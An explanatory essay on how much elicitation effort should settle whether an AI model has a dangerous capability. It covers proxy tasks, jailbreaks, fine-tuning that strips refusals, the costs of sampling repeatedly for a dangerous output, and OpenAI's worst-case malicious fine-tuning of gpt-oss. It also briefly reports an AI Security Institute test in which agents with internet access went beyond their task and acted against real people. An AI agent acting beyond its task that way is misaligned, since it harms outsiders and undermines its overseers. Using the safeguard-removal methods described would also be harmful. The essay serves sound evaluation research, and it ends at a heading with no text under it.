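# How much elicitation effort should decide whether an AI model has a dangerous capability

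## Why a test result depends on how hard the testers tried

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, can determine whether a company releases a model and which protections it has to build first. But the result also depends on how much help the testers give the model. A model that fails a hacking exercise in one short try may pass it when given a command line, more time and fifty tries, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Someone therefore has to decide how much help a model should get before its failure is treated as evidence that it lacks the ability.

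### From a feared harm to a test

Evaluators cannot test for a harm by causing it, such as by having a model design a pathogen and then releasing it. They instead use a proxy task, a safe exercise chosen so that a model too weak to complete it would also be too weak to enable the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early account of how developers could justify releasing advanced AI systems, gives a few examples of how to derive such tasks. In one, the outcome to prevent is a terrorist attack with a bioweapon, the terrorist's strategy is to ask a chatbot for a detailed recipe, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly. A model that cannot answer the questions presumably cannot write the recipe, but a model that answers them all may still be no use to someone working in a laboratory.

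Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out a cyber example in more detail. They start from an attacker, a method and a target: a technical person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They worry that the model lets this person work as well as someone one tier higher, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Evaluators run the exercises with the model alone or with people using it, and check whether the results reach the apprentice's level. They also have to explain why the exercises are a good proxy for real attacks, and might do so with expert opinion or experiments that set a human baseline.

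To turn a test score into a decision, a developer or regulator sets a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places this threshold at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that pose such risks until it has built sufficient safeguards.

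On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the upper level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model Astra can find unknown security holes in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction, if it has the right tools and access. That condition makes the claim depend on how much effort goes into equipping the model. The framework itself may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising it.

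### The kinds of effort

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and elicitation effort is everything testers put into that work. Prompting takes the least effort. A tester can ask the model to plan before it answers or to split a problem into parts. If the model declines dangerous requests, the tester can search for a jailbreak, a wording that gets around the refusal.

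A scaffold is software around the model that lets it act in steps, keep notes and use tools such as a command line or the internet. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, also lists set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Giving a model tools can make the test itself hazardous. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls before resuming most of its testing.

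Inference compute is the computation that a model uses while it works on a task. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and usually cap it with a token budget. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, a typical published limit is 64,000 tokens, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 million in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. To keep long runs within the amount of text the model could process at once, their software replaced the earlier steps with a summary written by the model once the text grew past 130,000 tokens. A low score under a tight cap is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed for lack of tokens rather than lack of skill.

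Testers also choose the number of attempts. They can restart a task several times and count any success, or let the model submit several answers within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five separate runs at a task for each test condition, with up to 999 submissions per run, and in one of their two conditions the model learned whether each submission was right. Whether an attacker would have such feedback depends on the kind of harm. Someone breaking into a server usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, while an amateur following a toxin recipe may not.

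Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model. Further training on a small set of examples can stop the model from refusing, and it can also train the model on the task being tested. *Safety Cases* recommends the second use for anyone who wants to rule out an ability. Red-teamers, who play the attacker for the developer, carry out the proxy tasks themselves, and the developer trains the model on records of their work.

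Elicitation takes skilled people and time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the red team's labour and skill with those of the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, and is probably more skilled, so its failure is some evidence that such terrorists would fail too. But no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Outside evaluators also often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that external testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

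Testers' access to the model limits what their effort can achieve. In what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, a tester can only send queries and read the responses, though the model may be a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's inner workings and fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access makes the inner workings fully available and lets the tester redesign the training signal.

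### Who can apply which kind

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that people outside the company can also use prompting, scaffolds and extra inference compute. The differences between what outsiders and the company can do begin with fine-tuning and access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

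| Kind of effort | Outside user of a public service | Thief of the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes, against refusals and filters | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold and tools | Yes, with public or home-made software | Yes | Yes, including in-house software |
| Token budget and attempts | As many as money and the provider's limits allow | As many as the thief's hardware allows | As many as the budget and release date allow |
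| Fine-tuning | Only where the provider offers it | Yes | Yes, with its own training staff |
| Expert labour | Anything from one amateur to a skilled group | Whatever the thief or a sponsor can hire | Own staff and outside specialists |
| Version without refusals | No, short of a jailbreak | Can make one | Yes |
| Full weights | No | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who downloads an openly published model can do whatever a thief could do with a stolen one, and Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer cannot effectively take such a model offline again. Safeguards offer little protection in either case, because fine-tuning can easily remove them, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites evidence of this. Some providers also let ordinary customers fine-tune models, so the distinction between users and thieves is not always clear. Charnock and colleagues give the example of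 OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

The developer has to test to a release deadline, even though its column looks the strongest throughout. Outsiders can keep testing for months after the release, with prompts and tools that did not exist when the developer's evaluation ended.

### What a failed test can prove

A developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by producing convincing successes. Showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because after any failure, another prompt, tool or round of training might have worked. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what more or better elicitation would show. It can be wide, as in a case cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where tool use, written step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, by up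 to 20 times. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Developers have nevertheless relied heavily on tests that models failed. An inability argument holds that a model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues specify that the model must lack it "even absent any safeguards", and they observed in late 2024 that developers largely relied on such arguments, whether or not they stated them. A developer that can no longer make this argument has to concede that the model has the capability and defend the release by arguing either that its safeguards keep anyone from using the capability or that the model would behave well regardless.

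*Safety Cases* takes the inability argument apart into the claims that it needs:

- The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause the harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those plans.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, whatever people do to it.

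Each of these, except the link between proxy task and plan, is a claim about effort, either the testers' or someone else's. For example, fine-tuning can fail because it lacks enough varied examples, or because the model would do the task best in a way that no human demonstrated.

A red team will probably miss the best scaffold for a task, so *Safety Cases* also calls for a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold. Developers can estimate this margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that manages only the simplest version is much further from the threshold than one that narrowly fails the full task. The margin also allows for the possibility that a model still in training may improve between evaluations, and some developers express it in months or in units of training compute.

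### Two ways for a threshold to go wrong

A developer can call a dangerous model safe (a false negative) or place heavy safeguards on a harmless one (a false positive). The Frontier Model Forum considers a missed harmful capability worse than some additional testing, and suggests that developers lean towards testing too many models. But a false positive costs more in safeguards than in testing, because safeguards cost money for as long as the model runs. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Safeguards also affect legitimate users, such as a security researcher whose ordinary request resembles an attack.

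More elicitation makes a false negative less likely, but its effect on false positives depends on what counts as false. Charnock and colleagues expect more time and access to reduce false positives, since evaluators can repeat their tests and put the results in context. But a developer that puts in far more effort than any attacker could may find a real ability that nobody outside the company will ever elicit. People will disagree about whether safeguards against that ability are a sensible precaution or a response to a false alarm.

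*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves open which level of elicitation effort should determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, on the grounds that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance.

Under the maximum standard, a model has a capability if some amount of elicitation, however large, could bring it out. Testers would try as hard as they can to elicit the capability and judge the model by its best result.

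Under the realistic-effort standard, a model has a capability if a plausible human actor could bring it out. Testers would estimate that actor's skill, money and access and try to match them.

Others would report an effort curve, which plots a model's performance against elicitation effort, instead of a result at one level of effort. The people deciding on safeguards would then see how well the model performs when testers put in a little effort and when they put in a lot.

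## What it means to say that a model can do something

The maximum standard and the realistic-effort standard both assume that the model already has a capability to find. If a model answers a question after a better prompt, it presumably already had the answer, but if it does so only after being trained on the answer, it may not have had it before. A definition of capability has to separate these cases, and the available definitions draw the line in different places.

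Suppose a model scores no better than chance on 200 four-option questions about bioweapons, a test much like the proxy task in *Safety Cases*. Someone then fine-tunes it on those questions and their answers, and it gets all of them right. The definitions differ on whether the original model had the ability and whether the fine-tuned model has it.

### The Codex definition

OpenAI's researchers first needed a definition for a different purpose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they presented Codex, a model that writes computer programs, and wanted to show that it sometimes gives users worse code than it could. That meant establishing what it could do. They call a model capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and they give two conditions, either of which is enough:

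- Someone can make the model perform the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by "model surgery" (direct changes to the model's inner workings), or by another technique that harnesses latent capabilities instead of adding new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task that it could not solve without performing this one.

Their own experiment needed only prompts. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, so the researchers concluded that it was capable of better code than it wrote after the buggy examples. The gap grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code closed only a little of it.

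Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, restated the definition in a 2021 call for research on evaluating alignment, and the discussion under her post raised a problem with each condition. Nobody had a precise criterion for when fine-tuning is light enough to reveal what a model could already do. One commenter pointed out that an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot establish that a model performs one task as a step in another, because the model may be computing something else that gives the same result. The reply was that this condition does need some assumptions about what goes on inside the model.

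The Codex definition has a bigger limitation for safety decisions. Each of its two conditions is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets neither might still have the ability. The definition therefore gives developers no way to show that a model lacks an ability, which an inability argument has to do.

The 200-question case is also a problem for the definition. Two hundred examples are very little data compared with a pre-training set, so fine-tuning on the answers stays well within the data limit. The phrase about latent capabilities presumably excludes this case, but the definition includes no test of whether a capability was latent. The researchers concede in a footnote that their definition "has various problems and subtleties".

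### Why bare possibility is too weak

A simpler definition would ignore whether a capability is latent and call a model capable of a task if it performs the task under at least one set of conditions. Philosophers have a similar account of human ability, which Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, calls possibilism. On this account, a person can do something if doing it is possible within some restricted range of circumstances. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think that machine-learning practitioners use a version of this account. In their formulation, a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the sampling settings and everything else that surrounds the trained weights.

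Harding and Sharadin show why the word "reliably" is needed by inventing a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a minute probability of writing anything a language model might write, including a working pathogen design, yet hardly anyone would say that it can design pathogens. Real language models also give some probability to an enormous number of token sequences, which is why *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls strict mathematical possibility "too weak for capability analysis".

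A model can reliably give the right answer just because the prompt contains it. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without doing the addition. A user could likewise paste in a complete toxin recipe and ask the model to repeat it. Changing the weights leaves even more room for supplying the answer, because enough training can put almost any short text into a model, even one that starts from random weights.

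Even the maximum standard needs some limit on what counts as eliciting an ability. Without one, the original model in the 200-question case would have had the ability simply because a suitable change to its weights exists. The same is true of almost every other language model, so a threshold defined this way would apply to almost all of them.

### Succeeding when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin take their remedy from a rival tradition in philosophy. G. E. Moore argued in 1912 that a person could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to, an idea that Jaster traces back to Hume. Similarly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, under some set of background conditions, the model must succeed across a range of queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was attempting the task.

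A model can "try" to add, in the sense used here, without having intentions. Its output counts as an attempt at addition if assuming that the model is adding predicts how the output would change when the input changes. In the test Harding and Sharadin propose, the output should change when someone alters a relevant detail, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when someone alters an irrelevant one, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. A model instructed to always output 57 fails because it still outputs 57 when the sum changes to 58.

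To apply the analysis, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that wasn't an attempt at the task. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. The evidence is weaker when fewer attempts remain. How reliable the model has to be depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

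This gives a principled reason not to count refusals as failures. Training a model on human feedback makes it attempt harmful tasks far less often, but according to Harding and Sharadin it has little effect on how well the model does when it attempts them. By contrast, asking a model to reason step by step raises its success rate on the tasks it attempts. A content filter that blocks every harmful output changes what the whole system can do in use, but the model behind it keeps its general ability. Inability arguments depend on this distinction because they are about the model behind the filter.

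Harding and Sharadin admit that one case is awkward for their view. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt a harmful task, most people would say the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by the probability the model gives to outputs that would count as an attempt. This seems reasonable to me in outline, but it leaves open how small a probability still counts as available.

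The analysis also changes how to compare two models. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best, because a prompt may suit one model and hamper another. They therefore object to giving models the same prompt, as the benchmarking project HELM deliberately did. An evaluator who tests a new model with prompts tuned for its predecessor may likewise underrate it. The analysis excludes prompts that give the answer away, because the model must be attempting the task. But it doesn't limit the search for the best conditions, so two models could both count as able even if one needs only a plain question and the other needs a prompt that took specialists a year to find.

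Harding and Sharadin would treat the 200-question case as involving two models, because they identify a model by its weights and fine-tuning changes those. If an evaluator alters a question so that a different option becomes correct, the fine-tuned model will probably still give the memorised answer. In that case it is recalling answers and lacks the general ability, though it can still answer those 200 questions in settings where no others come up. Harding and Sharadin count successful fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, provided the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the original training. But memorising 200 answers also takes very little compute, so meeting this condition cannot be enough.

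### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activations while it runs. They extracted such a pattern from Qwen1.5-14B by comparing its activations with and without a prompt to reason step by step, then adapted it to the smaller Qwen1.5-7B. This raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen1.5-7B reached 18.2% when prompted to reason step by step.

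They interpret this as amplifying an ability that lay dormant in the smaller model. That is plausible, but the pattern came from a larger model, so someone with only the smaller one could not have obtained it in this way. An ability that appears only after light fine-tuning could be latent under OpenAI's Codex definition, but Balasubramanian and colleagues would call it absent.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much general information fine-tuning puts into a model. The researchers note that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before fine-tuning, and that both scores can rise with more data. The difference matters for misuse because a latent ability may take little data and compute to bring out, so people with few resources could do it.

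Their method goes through the training examples in order. Before the model trains on an example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's own prediction. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a guess among four options costs 2 bits. They then subtract the average cost of a fresh example for the finished model and add up the differences:

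excess description length = sum over the training examples of (cost before training on the example − average cost of a fresh example for the finished model)

Suppose that two models start by guessing among four options, at 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.1 bits per fresh question. One gets there after 10 examples, taking 10 × 1.9 = 19 bits of information from the training data. The other improves evenly over 200 examples and takes about 190 bits. Because the slower model took ten times as much information to reach the same score, it is more natural to say that training taught it the ability.

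Memorising answers gives a total near zero. If no rule connects the 200 questions, the model guesses on every new one, at 2 bits, both during training and afterwards. Donoway and colleagues get the same result for random labels. A low total is not enough to show that an ability was latent, so an evaluator also has to check whether the model improved on fresh questions. The total also depends on the training method, and part of it can come from learning the answer format.

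### Effective procedures

Bare possibility does not include a way for someone to get the dangerous output from the model. In computability theory, an effective procedure is a finite list of exact instructions that a clerk could follow mechanically to reach the right answer in a finite number of steps. The term is useful for elicitation, though it is not established among evaluators. The nearest counterpart is probably what Li and Liu call accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets.

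For elicitation, an effective procedure has to meet four requirements:

- Someone who does not already have the answer can find the method.
- The method ends after a finite amount of work.
- That person can carry it out with the access, skill and hardware available.
- That person can recognise a success when one appears.

In computability theory, a function is computable if a method for computing it exists, even if nobody can identify that method. Consider a function that outputs 1 if Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, is true, and 0 if it is false. The function is computable because either "print 1" or "print 0" computes it, but nobody knows which. Similarly, a jailbreak can exist even if nobody knows how to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and knowing that one of them works does not help an attacker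 who cannot narrow the search.

Recognising success can be as hard as achieving it. A program that prints every possible text of 1,000 tokens would eventually print a working recipe, but it would also print countless recipes that fail, and the only skill needed would be telling them apart. A hacker can test an attack automatically by running it against the target, but checking a biological protocol may take a laboratory and several weeks.

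Fine-tuning on the 200 answers is finite and easy to carry out, but only someone who already has the answers can do it, so it does not count as an effective procedure for getting them out of the original model. If the fine-tuned model also did well on new questions whose answers the trainer did not know, fine-tuning would count, because the trainer would have got answers from the model that they had not supplied.

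### What repeated sampling costs

The simplest procedure is to ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to analyse how performance grows with the number of attempts. When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, it takes about 0.693/p attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. The table assumes a price of one cent per attempt. Its last column shows how many failures in a row a tester would need to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below p.

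| Success rate per attempt (p) | Attempts for an even chance | Cost at one cent each | Failures needed to rule out p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 69 | $0.69 | 300 |
| 10^-4 | 6,931 | $69 | 30,000 |
| 10^-6 | about 693,000 | about $6,900 | 3 million |
| 10^-12 | about 693 billion | about $6.9 billion | 3 trillion |

In the last two rows the dangerous output is equally possible, but an individual could pay for one search and few governments would pay for the other. A tester who relies on brute force needs about four times as many attempts as an attacker who accepts a 50% chance of success.

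These prices leave out the cost of checking the answers. If each answer took a $100 test, the search at p = 10^-6 would cost about $69 million. A cheap but imperfect check may not help much. If it wrongly accepted one bad answer in 1,000, the attacker would have roughly 700 false successes by the time there was an even chance of a real one.

Applying the formula to an average success rate also gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and never solves any in the other half. It will solve no more than half the problems however often it tries, but putting its average success rate of 10% into the formula gives 99.5% success after 50 attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of success for each problem separately and then average the results.

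Training can shorten the search. Reinforcement learning on language models usually rewards good responses while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Li and Liu show that, under this penalty, the ideal new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A response with an old probability of 10^-6 needs a reward about 13β higher to overtake one with an old probability of one half. At 10^-12, it needs a reward about 27β higher. The required reward gap roughly doubles, while the expected number of samples needed to find the response rises by a factor of a million. But training cannot reward a response that it has never produced, so someone still has to find the response by sampling or provide a demonstration.

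Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding smaller steps. They trained models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. A chain of five independent steps succeeds 0.24% of the time if each step succeeds 30% of the time, and about 17% of the time if each step succeeds 70% of the time. In their experiments, the correlation between the product of the single-step success rates and success on whole problems ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. A trainer might therefore be able to bring out a dangerous ability without ever seeing the full task done.

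### Ability relative to a budget

Wang and colleagues include a budget of attempts in their definition of capability. They call a problem feasible for a model if each attempt has at least a 12.5% chance of success, so that eight attempts produce at least one success on average. They treat a problem as beyond the model if the success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. They call problems in between transitional.

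By this definition, the model cannot solve the five-step problem, where its success rate is 0.24%, and training that raises the rate to 17% creates a new capability. An attacker with a reliable way to check answers would have an even chance of solving it within about 285 attempts, for less than $3 at one cent each. Li and Liu would probably say that the ability was already in the tail of the model's behaviour, where answers are rare but appear with enough sampling, and that training only made it more frequent. They use "creation" only for training that extends what the model can reach. Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts each side allows.

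The 200-question case shows that a budget is not enough. With four options per question, the original model is right 25% of the time by guessing, so every question is already feasible for it by Wang and colleagues' numbers. Their experiments avoid this problem because the models had to produce exact answers in systems absent from their training data. Li and Liu's verdict depends on whether the behaviour is answering any one question correctly, which the model can readily do by guessing, or answering all 200 correctly, which has a probability of about 10^-120 by guessing. A usable definition therefore needs both a budget and some protection against luck and memorisation, such as fresh questions or Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts.

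Jaster argues that a person has an ability if they succeed in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations, which makes ability a matter of degree. Balasubramanian and colleagues' formal definition similarly requires good average performance across queries and prompts. Averages measure ordinary usefulness well but the potential for misuse less well, because an attacker who finds the one prompt in 1,000 that works can use it every time.

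Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that could not create malware by itself. Budgets, access and ways of checking answers belong to people, so a definition that includes them describes a model together with its user. The maximum and realistic-effort standards differ on who that user should be.

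## The case for judging by the most that can be elicited

A standard for elicitation effort has to specify whose budget and skill it assumes. The maximum standard assumes the strongest searcher imaginable, which taken literally means one with unlimited compute, time and attempts. Nobody seems to defend that version as a working rule. Under the closest version that people do defend, testers should use every technique known to work and stop only when more effort would add little.

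### The version that people defend

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what a developer has to assume to conclude that a model is safe when tests find no dangerous capability. One assumption is that the testers elicited the model's abilities adequately, and what counts as adequate depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the assumption by giving testers more access to the model than attackers get. For example, testers might be able to fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public has only a monitored service.

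Barnett and Thiergart ask for more elicitation when the worry is that the model could cause harm on its own. Testers then have no human attacker to match, so they need to get close to the "true limit" of what the model can do. This is probably the strongest demand anyone makes, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how a developer could currently show that it had met this standard.

Goemans and colleagues consider human attackers and require more elicitation effort for more sophisticated ones. The highest level is state-of-the-art elicitation, which combines prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Testers keep revising these on a practice set of tasks, which is expensive, but they can stop once the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they continue as long as some known approach would predictably produce a large improvement.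 They can also follow public leaderboards for AI agents to see which techniques work for others.

### Mistakes that a developer cannot take back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some chance to correct a false negative. Goemans and colleagues rely on this for new kinds of cyberattack that no test could anticipate. In their template, the developer monitors how people use the model, revises its safety case when a new risk appears, and takes the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

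None of these measures works once the weights are public or stolen. The evaluation then has to account for anything anyone might do with a copy for as long as copies exist. Goemans and colleagues therefore want a more comprehensive and future-proof analysis of the risks before an open release.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap doesn't widen, a cyber ability that one company keeps behind its safeguards will be available in a downloadable model within a year. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may only delay this. AISI found such filtering effective in open-weight protein models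 but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The number of people searching matters too. Suppose each new idea for getting a dangerous result out of a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. A test team that tries 1,000 ideas has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, while outsiders who try 100,000 between them have a more than 99.99% chance. Whoever succeeds can publish the method, and everyone else can use it without searching.

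This calculation overstates the crowd's chance of success because it treats every attempt as a new idea. If the 100,000 attempts contain only 5,000 different ideas, the chance falls to about 39%, which is still four times the test team's. Outsiders also have a harder time with a hosted model, since the provider can close accounts and block jailbreaks as it discovers them. The argument for maximum effort is therefore strongest for models whose weights the developer plans to publish or cannot protect from theft.

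### Tests give a lower bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a system can do, and cautions that it is unclear how far success in one context carries over to another. A failed test does not establish an upper bound on the system's abilities.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this asymmetry mathematically. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity and assumes that each test detects ability at some level of that scale. An AI system has a true level, y. Tests above y always fail, while tests below y may succeed or miss the ability. Evaluators estimate the system's level as the highest at which any test succeeds.

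For the estimate to come out at some level x or lower, every test between x and y has to miss. Bova and colleagues write r(u) for the sensitivity of the tests at level u, meaning the rate at which they detect ability there. The probability that the estimate is no higher than x is then

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If the sensitivity is a constant, k, the integral is just k(y − x). A developer with a threshold at level T will therefore notice that a system has crossed it with probability

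P = 1 − exp(−k(y − T))

Suppose the threshold is at 6 and k is 2. A system at exactly 6 has no chance of being caught, because it can pass only tests at or below the threshold. At 6.5 the chance is 63%, and at 7.5 it is 95%. The table gives the same calculation for other sensitivities. The middle column shows how far the estimate is below the true value on average, for a system well above the bottom of the scale.

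| Sensitivity (k) | Average shortfall | Distance past the threshold for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Gaps in the tests distort the estimate more than low sensitivity does. If the hardest test is at level 5, the estimate can never exceed 5, and any improvement in the system beyond that level adds its full amount to the shortfall. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers. The nearby tests track steady progress, and the harder ones limit the delay before evaluators notice that a system has crossed a threshold.

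Their model has no separate term for elicitation, but more effort would presumably make the tests more sensitive. If so, more effort always brings the estimate closer to the truth and never pushes it too high, as a supporter of the maximum standard would hope. The model also shows how effort and safety margins can replace each other, because evaluators with less sensitive tests need to place their alarm further below the dangerous level.

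These results assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. In practice, a model can pass such a test, for instance because it has memorised the answers. If a battery contains 20 tests above the true level, and each has a 5% chance of a false pass, there is a 64% chance of at least one false pass. Because the estimate is the highest success, one false pass makes it too high. More attempts at each test would make a false pass more likely.

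The assumption also hides the disagreement between the standards, because the mathematical model takes the true level of ability as given. Supporters of the maximum standard define that level as whatever the greatest effort could reach, so extra effort cannot overshoot it. Supporters of the realistic-effort standard would define it as what a plausible actor could reach, which a test team with far more resources could easily overshoot. The mathematics shows how tests miss ability once people agree on a definition, but it gives no basis for choosing between the two.

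### The price of missing a capability

The case for extra elicitation effort is stronger when missing a capability could be catastrophic. Suppose that missing one would do 1,000 times as much harm as applying unnecessary safeguards. The safeguards would then be worth applying whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 1 in 1,000.

Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model has the capability at 10% before testing, and their elicitation would reveal the capability 90% of the time if the model had it. If testing doesn't reveal it, the chance falls to about 1.1%, still eleven times the 1 in 1,000 at which they could do without the safeguards. To reach that level, they would need elicitation that works 99.1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an evaluation good enough for ordinary product testing might be far too weak for a bioweapons threshold.

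The same reasoning limits how far testers should go. Once the remaining chance that the model has the capability is below 1 in 1,000, further elicitation cannot change the decision unless it finds something. A capability also can't cause a loss unless someone, or the model acting alone, can use it. If eliciting it takes more computing power than anyone will ever have, missing it does no harm. High stakes therefore justify a very thorough search, but only for capabilities that could eventually be used.

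### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

OpenAI probably came closest to applying the maximum standard when it tested its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company used what they called malicious fine-tuning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a large computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

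They did this with reinforcement learning. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared the results with those of other open models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High capability level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but not substantially so. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

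This is a much more convincing test than asking the released model dangerous questions and recording its refusals. OpenAI used training methods and staff that few attackers could match, and it tested a model that it could not recall after release. But the conclusion depends partly on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If earlier tests had underestimated o3, a result below o3 would be less reassuring. People who downloaded gpt-oss could also keep trying after OpenAI stopped.

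The maximum standard is a test of whether a model has a dangerous capability, while the comparison with other open models is a test of how much risk it adds. A model could have a dangerous capability and still add little risk because attackers already have another model that is just as good. That might be a sound reason to release it, but it would not show that the model lacks the capability. If every developer relied on this comparison, each could also release a model slightly more dangerous than the last.

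### What happens without a limit

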